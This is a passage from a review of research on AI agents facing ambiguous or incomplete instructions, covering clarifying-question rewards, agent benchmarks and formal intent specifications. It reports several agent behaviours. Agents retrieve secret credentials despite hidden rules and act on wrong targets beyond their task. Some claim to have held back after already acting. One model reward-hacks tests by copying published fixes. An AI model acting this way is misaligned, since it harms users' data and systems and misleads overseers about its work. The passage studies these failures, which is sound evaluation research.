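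The reward for when to ask depends on whether the dataset labels a question as ambiguous:

- The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question.
- It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous question without asking.
- It loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear question.
- It gets nothing if it answers a clear question directly.

If the chance that a question is ambiguous is *q*, these numbers give an average reward of 0.6*q* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*q* for not asking. On this reward alone, asking is better when *q* is above one third. A developer training a payments assistant would probably want a lower threshold, and could get it by increasing the penalty for failing to ask.

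The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply helped. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. CIGAsk then multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities by 0.3. If the reply "the one from this morning" raises the probability of "1,200 euros" from 0.15 to 0.90, the reward is 0.3 × ln(0.90/0.15), or about 0.54. If the assistant had instead asked "Could you provide more context?" and the owner had replied "I mean the Acme invoice", the probability would have barely changed and the reward would have been near zero.

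The main test used 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, such as a request for an amount from a table that lists both 2018 and 2019 figures. GPT-4o played the user and was told which figure the user wanted. The answer score below measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Every row uses Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
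|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained only on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for how | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |

Each reward does roughly what its designers intended. Without the reward for when to ask, the model rarely asks. Without the reward for how to ask, it still asks about most ambiguous questions but gives worse answers afterwards.

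Only about 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so the 26% in the last column means that most of CIGAsk's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. In 100 typical questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its requests would be unneeded. A version built on Google's Gemma-2-9B did much better, asking about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. Its answer score was 0.774, compared with 0.726 for SGP, an earlier training method using the same model, although the two tests followed different procedures.

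The results come from single training runs on small models, with a cooperative simulated user. When a weaker model played the user and often misstated the user's intent, CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.677. The method also needs training data in which the ambiguous questions are already labelled.

Pranav M R and colleagues avoid those labels by creating the gaps themselves. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide up to 15 details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and is rewarded according to the share of hidden details it recovers. When allowed one question per hidden detail, Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of them before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking rather than better guessing.

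The trained model was less good at stopping at the right point. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked fewer than there were hidden details, and it recovered fewer of those details. This is unsurprising, because it had a fixed number of questions during training and so never had to decide whether another was worth asking.

### The burden on users

One objection to training models to ask questions is that people will get tired of answering them. Worse, an owner who sees a question before every payment may start clicking the first option without reading it, and the assistant would then learn very little from the answers.

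One reply is that the calculation should include the burden. If interrupting the owner during a busy hour is three times as annoying as usual, *c* is 3 and the break-even probability is 7.5%. *c* should also include any effect on later questions. If one more question today makes the owner one percentage point more likely to approve a wrong payment tomorrow, that adds 0.4 units to *c*.

Questions are also less useful when people answer them carelessly. If the assistant's own guess has a 15% chance of being wrong, and an owner who has stopped reading picks the wrong invoice 15% of the time, asking takes up the owner's time without reducing the chance of error.

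Another reply is that asking better questions can reduce how many are needed. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of agents handling simulated retail and airline requests. Before training, the model stepped in 4.2 times per task, and the agents' success rate was 14.9%, slightly below the 15.4% without it. After training with a reward similar to the one CIGAsk uses for how to ask, it stepped in 1.3 times per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The gain is small, but the untrained model's results show that extra questions can fail to improve success.

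Pranav M R and colleagues measured the burden of answering questions in a study of 76 people. Over 456 rounds, participants tried to recreate a photograph by describing it to an assistant and answering its questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per round on average and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained version. The images' likeness to the photograph also improved about twice as much between the first request and the final result, though both gains were small.

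But the questions and answers were longer, and total dialogue rose from 195 words to 267. The researchers caution that their measurements don't show whether the work felt easier. The assistant kept asking until the participant stopped it or it reached 15 questions, so the study tested how well it asked questions but not its ability to decide when to ask.

Neither study tested whether people stop reading questions after weeks of answering them. The experiment on everyday decisions suggests they might, since answering questions made participants less careful, but it covered only a single session. A firm could test this by setting the assistant's threshold for asking questions lower for one group of staff than for another. After a month, it could send both groups the same dummy requests and compare how often each group chooses the wrong invoice.

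## Testing agents on incomplete instructions

A sound rule for asking questions is of little use if an assistant ignores it while carrying out a task, such as searching a ledger and making payments. Researchers test for this by giving agents deliberately incomplete instructions and recording what they do.

Testers usually start from a task with complete instructions. Suppose the full request is "Pay Acme's invoice for 1,200 euros from the business account, and leave the payroll records alone." A tester could make the goal vague by writing "Sort out the Acme invoice", which might mean paying it, disputing it or filing it. The tester could also drop the amount or the part about payroll. The ledger, the tools and the reference intent stay the same, so the assistant still passes only if it pays 1,200 euros from the business account and leaves the payroll records alone.

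Comparing an assistant's results on complete and incomplete versions of the same task separates the effect of the missing information from the difficulty of the task. An assistant that fails both versions equally often may simply be bad at handling payments.

### Unfinished work and broken rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and scheduling meetings. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (which files, sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must leave alone) are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the version with a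 missing goal includes the file name but no instruction for what to do with it.

The researchers ran five models (two from the GPT-5.6 family, two from DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. An agent *completes* a task if it produces the required result through the required steps. It *complies* if it breaks none of the rules in the full version, including any that its version left out. It succeeds only if it does both.

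| Version of the request | Completes | Complies | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. Unclear context also increased token use the most. Agents used about 67,000 more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run than with full instructions, probably because they searched through and compared possible sources.

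Users will usually notice an unfinished job, but a broken rule may leave no trace in the result. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, under full instructions and ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent broke an access rule in five of the runs, in at least one case by retrieving secret material. Similarly, Acme gets its 1,200 euros and the owner sees the same confirmation whether or not the assistant read everyone's salary while making the payment. Only the log of its actions would show the difference. A tester who checked only whether tasks were completed would conclude that removing the constraints did no harm, since agents completed slightly more tasks without them.

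However, the 73-point drop exaggerates how badly agents judge what they may do. None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded, and the wording of the requests helps explain why. In the meeting task, the full request forbids the agent to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes credentials. The version with a missing constraint omits both the rule and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows that instruction will break the hidden rule. The researchers' instructions for writing these versions allow such prompts, so this was not a slip in one task.

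The ambiguous version is a fairer test. It tells the agent not to retrieve anything clearly secret, but also describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. Compliance across the ambiguous versions fell 52 points to 46.6%, which is the better figure for how agents handle unclear limits.

### What asking could recover

Since nobody replied to the agents, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have changed. Whenever an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task:

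estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the success rate in the three matching runs with full instructions. If an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeded in two of the three runs with full instructions, its score rises from 0 to 0.67. The researchers then average the scores over all runs.

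When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the estimate raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, and the estimate raises success from zero to 3.2%. A missing goal is hard to overlook, but agents have little reason to ask about a constraint they don't know exists.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate makes two generous assumptions about the questions that agents did ask. The first is that each question brought back all the missing information, even if the agent had asked about only part of it. The second is that asking a question undoes whatever the agent did before, so an agent that opened the credentials and then asked about a file format counts as if it had never opened them. The estimate doesn't measure what agents could gain by asking more often.

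How often an agent asked depended heavily on its harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Switching from one of those, OpenClaw, to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's observed success rate by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest with incomplete ones.

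In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much agents benefit from having their questions answered. They removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On one of the benchmarks, which tests agents on a wide range of tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of tasks with one detail missing when it couldn't ask questions, and being able to ask added 13.2 percentage points. With two details missing, it solved 38.7% without asking, and being able to ask added 41.9 points.

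The recovery is more informative than the initial drop. Half of the tasks in that comparison were ones agents had failed in every trial without the missing detail, so low scores were almost guaranteed.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording can do more damage than leaving something out. An agent told to use "the file" often picks one and carries on, whereas an agent given no file at all may realise that it needs to ask. In the AM-Bench results, ambiguous goals seem to do more damage than missing ones only if somebody answers the agent's questions. Without answers, agents succeeded half as often with a missing goal as with an ambiguous one. However, they asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing, and their estimated success rate with answers is higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%).

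### Acting on the wrong thing

AM-Bench shows whether an agent finished the job and kept to the rules. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, looked more closely at what agents do to the wrong object. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They then varied the wording of the request in three ways:

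- *Intent clarity* has four levels and concerns how plainly the request states the action and the setting.
- *Target certainty* has four levels, from naming one exact object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- *Blast radius* has two levels, a contained system or a shared one where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

The combinations give 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 requests in all. The agents worked without asking for approval of individual actions. A program compared the system before and after each run to identify what had changed. In a *safe success*, the agent performed the intended action and nothing else. In a *wrong target* error, it acted on something other than the intended object. An action is *out of scope* if it goes further than the task requires, for instance because the agent used a command that deletes too much. A single run can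 include both a wrong target and an out-of-scope action.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
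| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports at least one of these violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often stopped without changing anything. A user who wants to know how often a request will end badly needs the lower range, while the higher range shows how unreliable the agents were once they decided to act.

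Unclear targets reduced safe successes more than unclear intent did. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the request named the exact object to 8.6% when the wording was vaguest, and actions on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Unclear intent lowered safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. The owner who types "Pay the Acme invoice" has made the more dangerous kind of omission, because the request states the action but doesn't specify which invoice to pay.

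Agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), even though mistakes on shared systems can do wider damage. Agents that weighed expected losses would have held back much more often on shared systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent a question to ask, such as "Which branch?", whereas a warning that the system is shared suggests danger without pointing to any missing fact.

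The share of runs in which agents asked questions ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked. A ranking by completed tasks alone would put it first. Haiku asked often in both harnesses, but Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes it easier to ask, though they didn't test this.

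The figures for how often agents asked questions should be read with caution, because a language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and other endings. A human checker agreed with it in 85 of 100 cases and couldn't classify seven. The tested models are also small or no longer current, and an approval step would have caught some of the mistakes. Still, naming the target had such a large effect that anyone giving an agent a task should name the exact object.

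### Pairs that punish both kinds of mistake

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores caution and usefulness together, because an agent could avoid mistakes such as deleting the wrong branch by refusing every request. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. The change might remove a necessary detail, add a contradiction or make a tool fail. Sometimes it is visible in the request, and sometimes the agent can discover it only by using its tools.

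An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25% on average. For the accounts assistant, the ledger might contain one Acme invoice in one half of a pair and two in the other.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. They got 61% of pairs right when tools were missing or broken, but only 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Newer models have also appeared since the test.

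Agents can also hold back badly in ways that a single score doesn't show. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but never told the user why it had stopped. In 2.6%, it claimed to have held back after it had already acted or delivered the result. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the work, agents had already seen the evidence in 74% of the failures and gone ahead anyway, so late discovery doesn't explain most of these failures.

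Liu and colleagues also found little sign that agents are more careful when an action would change something. Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved such an action and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Together with the blast-radius result, this is a good reason for the harness to enforce checks on large payments instead of relying on the model to identify them as risky.

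### Intent that changes during the task

In all of these tests, the user's goal is fixed from the start. Tack and colleagues built conversations in which the user's wishes change. They used a language model to help write the earlier messages. The last message brings the user's wishes into line with the original task, so each benchmark's original answers can still be used.

Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, move the search to Brooklyn, or decide to book a table instead of just finding one. Each kind of change occurs twice, so a conversation has up to seven user messages.

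GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of school-level maths problems when it saw the whole problem at once, but 80.5% when the problem was given over the course of a conversation. On writing database queries, its score fell from 80% to 71%. The user has stated every requirement by the last message, so these losses can't come from missing information. The model has to work out which earlier details still apply. An accounts assistant would have to do the same if the owner wrote "Pay the 12,000 one" and later "No, the small one first".

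The results on repairing software are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% and DeepSeek V3.2 didn't fall at all. Tack and colleagues found that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through files. The zeros therefore reflect how the agents spent a limited budget more than whether they understood the user. There were also only 50 tasks, so each one changes a score by two percentage points.

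### The reference-intent problem

Each of these benchmarks scores agents against an intention that its authors chose, which is sometimes a poor guide to what anyone typing the request would want. The agent told to "pick a suitable summary" of a file fails if it writes a clear paragraph about the contents, because the reference intent is still a line count. A real user might well have preferred the paragraph. The researchers created the request by making a different one vaguer, so nobody ever typed those words wanting a line count. Part of the 57-point drop in completion therefore measures how badly agents guess an author's choice. Asking for clarification doesn't help the score either, because a run that stops to wait for an answer counts as incomplete.

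Pu and colleagues address this most directly. They run several trials of each altered task, and if every trial reaches the same "wrong" result, a language model checks whether the agents did what the new wording asked. For example, removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for all users. Pu and colleagues discard such cases, which made up 18 of the 233 candidates from one benchmark. The filter would probably miss the file summary, though, because agents could write different but reasonable summaries.

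Ji and colleagues concede that an agent may occasionally take a defensible action that their scoring doesn't credit. The mistakes in the tasks are realistic because they are based on real incidents, but those incidents don't show which object a particular user would mean by "the old one". AgentAbstain avoids much of this problem in tasks where the agent should hold back, because a scorer doesn't need to know which invoice the owner meant. Three people independently checked 100 of the pairs and judged between 94 and 98 of them well designed. AgentAbstain is therefore the best model for a test of the Acme request, although it scores refusing to pay the same as asking which invoice to pay.

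Hidden constraints are also hard to test fairly. Testers can't leave them out, because unstated limits are part of a user's intent. A competent bookkeeper would stay out of the payroll records without being told, but couldn't know that a "validation packet" contains passwords if its label says it is needed for the job. A fair test would include a hidden limit only if competent people, given the same request and tool descriptions, usually respected it. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison, and Liu and colleagues leave a human baseline to future work. Tack and colleagues avoid the problem by having the user state everything before the end, but their test can't show whether an agent notices what a user has left unsaid.

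These tests also don't realistically represent how users answer an agent's questions. AM-Bench replaces the answers with an estimate, and neither UnderSpecBench nor AgentAbstain lets the conversation continue after the agent asks. Tack and colleagues mostly use scripted messages. LHAW's simulated user does reply, but it is given the missing text, answers questions about that text, and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else.

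A real owner who has forgotten about the second invoice might reply "the Acme one, obviously", or pick the wrong amount. CIGAsk's answer score dropped when the simulated user was less reliable, so asking would probably help less with real users than it did in LHAW. To measure the difference, a tester could put the agents' questions to the people who wrote the original requests, without showing them the reference answer, and rerun the same tasks with their replies.

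## Turning a request into a specification that can be checked

The benchmarks in the previous section can score an agent because each task has a written goal. Someone could do the same for a real user's request before an assistant acts on it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title to mean automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. A *specification* states what a program must do, but not how. Most of this research concerns code, but the same ideas apply to a request to make a payment.

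### From a request to a specification

Lahiri's main example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes a program for the first reading without mentioning the second. The program runs and looks right, so a user who wanted the second reading may not notice that the 2 is still in the list.

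Lahiri describes four kinds of specification that could settle the matter:

- A *test* pairs an input with the expected output, for example [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with [1, 3, 4].
- A *code contract* is a condition that the software checks whenever the program runs. For the second reading, every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result.
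- A *logical contract* states such conditions in a language designed for proofs, such as Dafny. A tool called a verifier then tries to prove that the program meets them for every possible input.
- A *domain-specific language* is a small language for one type of task. A specification in it is complete enough for software to generate the program directly.

Tests take little work but cover only the inputs someone thought of. Contracts cover every input the program receives, but they catch a mistake only when it happens. Proofs cover every possible input but take the most work. Lahiri advises starting with tests where a request is most likely to be ambiguous, and using contracts or proofs only where reliability matters.

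Some evidence suggests that models can write useful specifications. Lahiri reports that contracts written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. In a more demanding task, a system called 3DGen translated the published standards for 20 network data formats into a domain-specific language, and other software turned the result into provably correct code. However, those standards are long documents written to be exact, while a user's request can be as short as "Pay the Acme invoice".

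### Soundness and completeness

A specification can be wrong, so researchers need a way to measure its quality. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Neither property is enough on its own, because a useless specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound, and an equally useless one that rejects everything is perfectly complete.

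Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, shows how to measure both properties from tests alone, before anyone has written the program. The specification is sound with respect to a set of tests if it accepts the correct output for every input. To measure completeness, a tool changes, or *mutates*, the correct outputs and counts how many of the resulting wrong answers the specification rejects:

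completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

The tool tries up to five wrong outputs per test. It creates them by flipping true and false, adding a small number to an integer or subtracting one, changing or adding a character in a string, and dropping or inserting an element in a list.

In one example from the study, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. The expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because a list with no elements can't break either rule. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result contains 4 and 5, yet the specification also accepted 4 alone or 5 alone. Its completeness score was 0.6. The fix is to require that an element is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

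A tester could easily make the same mistake with the Acme payment. Suppose the correct outcome is a single transfer of 1,200 euros to Acme from the business account, and the tester tries five wrong outcomes: paying nothing, paying a different supplier, paying from the payroll account, paying both Acme invoices, and paying 12,000 euros instead of 1,200.

| Rules in the specification | Newly rejected | Completeness |
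|---|---|---|
| Every transfer settles an open Acme invoice | Different supplier | 0.2 |
| Also, every transfer comes from the business account | Payroll account | 0.4 |
| Also, there is exactly one transfer | Nothing paid, both invoices paid | 0.8 |
| Also, the amount is 1,200 euros | 12,000 euros paid | 1.0 |

An assistant that did nothing would pass if the first rule were the only one. A competent bookkeeper could have written the first three rules without asking anyone, but the fourth has to come from the owner.

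A perfect score means only that the specification rejected the wrong outputs it was tested on. Lahiri's contract for removing duplicates rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] but accepts [4, 3, 1], which has the right numbers in a different order. A tool that only drops or inserts elements would never generate that output. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a real case in which a mutation-based check accepted a specification for filtering odd numbers that didn't require the program to preserve their order.

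The 2024 tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications in its dataset. Its scores mostly agreed with the human ratings, and it found at least three "strong" specifications that were too weak. It also exposed errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25. The method depends on someone supplying correct outputs.

### Asking the user where programs disagree

TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, gets those outputs from the user by asking a few carefully chosen questions. It works in a loop:

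1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs for the request, along with a set of possible tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the candidates and shows the user the best one.
4. The user answers that a correct program should pass the test, that it should fail, or that the input is one the program was never meant to handle.
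5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and moves on to another test.

Each test divides the candidates into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. Suppose six of ten candidates for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number and four remove repeated numbers altogether. All ten treat [1, 2, 3] the same way, so a test on that list scores 0. A test stating that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 2, 3, 4] divides them six to four and scores 0.67. If the user rejects that test, the six candidates that pass it are eliminated. Scoring tests this way follows the principle that a question is only worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does.

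However, if all ten candidates keep one copy, no test will separate them, so nothing prompts TiCoder to ask about the other reading. A useless question can also score highly. For one function meant to handle only non-empty lists, the top-ranked test used an empty one. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73, but answering that the input was out of bounds eliminated no candidates.

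Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers. Each programmer completed three short tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to pick the correct program out of five or recognise that none was correct. One assistant displayed all five programs. The other two first asked the programmer about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

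| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all the programs | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Asks whether each test should pass or fail | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Asks the user to supply each test's output | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not, and neither are the differences in time. Supplying an output seems to be harder than judging one. When asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0, half the participants answered 3. Everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it.

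These results are promising, but the study was small and tightly controlled. The researchers chose the tasks, the five programs and the tests in advance, and made sure the tests would eliminate at least one wrong program. Participants couldn't edit the request or the code. Lahiri's 2026 article calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. More importantly, they worked from a description someone else had written, and the interviewer answered their questions about it. The study therefore shows that tests help people find a program that matches a known intent, but it is much weaker evidence that tests help people who are still unsure what they want.

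A wrong answer from the user eliminates every correct program. The larger experiments avoided this problem by using a simulated user who always answered according to a reference solution. In one, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct for 67.1% of problems before any questions, 81.6% after one pass-or-fail question and 83.7% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first question. Real users would probably gain less, because they can answer wrongly.

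### What a proof leaves open

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes a fully verified pipeline with three stages: a model writes a specification from the request, writes a program to satisfy it, and produces a proof that the program does so. A verifier can check the proof mechanically. But if the specification describes the wrong reading of "remove duplicates", the program will provably do the wrong thing on every list that contains a repeated number.

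*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem in terms of sets. Let *U* be the set of programs that would satisfy the user, and *S* the set of those that meet the specification. A proof shows that a program is in *S*, but no software can test whether it is in *U*, because *U* exists only in the user's mind. Even a faithful specification usually makes *S* larger than *U*, since people leave things out. A request to create a file at a certain location, for instance, doesn't specify who should own the file or what it should contain.

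Their system, Astrogator, therefore shows the user a formal query written in language close to ordinary English and asks them to confirm it. It then checks whether generated programs for configuring computers match the query. On 21 tasks, it verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These figures don't measure how often a user would notice a mistake in the query.

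Only the owner can say which invoice they meant, but they may not notice when a specification written in formal logic names the wrong one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether formal specifications would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish a game. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve both valid and invalid specifications.

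More familiar notation may help. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets people without programming experience specify what a web application should do by clicking on its buttons and fields. A user might specify that pressing "Apply" on a discount code must change the displayed total, and the tool checks the code for a path where the total stays the same. It caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted, compared with at most 26 for language models asked to find bugs. But the simple notation limits what users can specify. It could fully express only 11 of the 23 naturally occurring faults that the researchers examined.

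### Comparing two specifications

If users are unreliable checkers, models can instead write the specification twice to see whether the versions agree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as age limits. One model wrote a specification from the text, another separately wrote a program from the same text, and a verifier compared the two. Even with the same model in both roles, the specification and program agreed in only 59.3% of the cases that could be compared, and directly contradicted each other in 26.4%.

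This is partly because the instructions told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the clinicians intended. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and verification succeeded at once in 50 of 52 cases. The models agreed because they worked from the same list, so any mistake in it would have gone unnoticed.

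Independent attempts can also share a mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to specify a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is none. Five attempts were correct. Eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1 as an answer, so a vote would have produced the wrong specification.

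They address this by making the model write the specification in two artificial languages whose structures differ so much that it can't reuse the same formula. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative. (Dai and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri, so they call a specification that is too permissive "unsound".) The method reduces shared errors but can't supply information missing from the request. For example, two equivalent specifications could both require the assistant to pay 12,000 euros. But when the versions disagree, the difference may reveal an ambiguity to ask the user about.

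Training can widen the gap between a specification and what the user wants. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that a model rewarded for passing tests learns to exploit whatever the tests fail to capture. Across three sets of software tasks, the team's model initially solved 28.57% by illegitimate means, such as looking up the published fix. Tests alone couldn't detect this, because a copied fix passes them too. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored how the model worked, the share fell to 0.56%.

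### Checks while the assistant is working

Nobody will write a specification in advance for most requests to an assistant. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the user's past corrections. If the user once told the assistant not to pay suppliers from the payroll account, LiveAsset would store that requirement with the reason for it and any relevant facts. When a similar request arrives, LiveAsset gives the assistant the stored requirements. Before the reply reaches the user, a language model judges whether each requirement is met, unmet or irrelevant, and sends the work back if any is unmet.

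The researchers tested this final check on 20 research and reporting tasks, running each twice with two models. The table shows how many of the requirements learned from earlier corrections the work met before and after the check.

| Model | Before the check | After the check | Runs that passed despite an unmet requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 86.0% | 92.1% | 6 of 38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90.2% | 93.3% | 4 of 40 |

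LiveAsset's check flagged 19 unmet requirements, and the agents corrected 18 of them. But the published percentages imply that about 30 requirements were unmet at the start, so the check missed roughly a third. A rival system, TellOnce, which turns corrections into fixed rules, did worse. Its checks passed 16 of 38 runs and 19 of 40 with a requirement still unmet. Switching off LiveAsset's check lowered satisfaction by 0.9 to 9.2 percentage points across three benchmarks. The full system used about a third to a half more tokens than an agent with no memory of earlier corrections.

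All the corrections came from simulated users, and these tests repeated the same requests that had led to the corrections. The results therefore show how well an agent follows what a user has already explained, but not whether it would understand a new request the first time.

LiveAsset's check also comes after the agent's tools have acted. That is early enough to fix a report, but a payment from the wrong account would already have gone through. *VeriSafe Agent* (2025) describes a system for phone apps that checks each action before the phone carries it out. The system translates the user's instruction into a logical formula and tests the proposed action against it. If the action fails the check, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

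A payments assistant needs a check at that point, but the check is reliable only if the formula correctly translates the user's request. If the model has mistakenly turned "the Acme invoice" into the number of the 12,000-euro invoice, the check will approve the wrong payment and block the right one.

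## Looking for the user's intent inside the model

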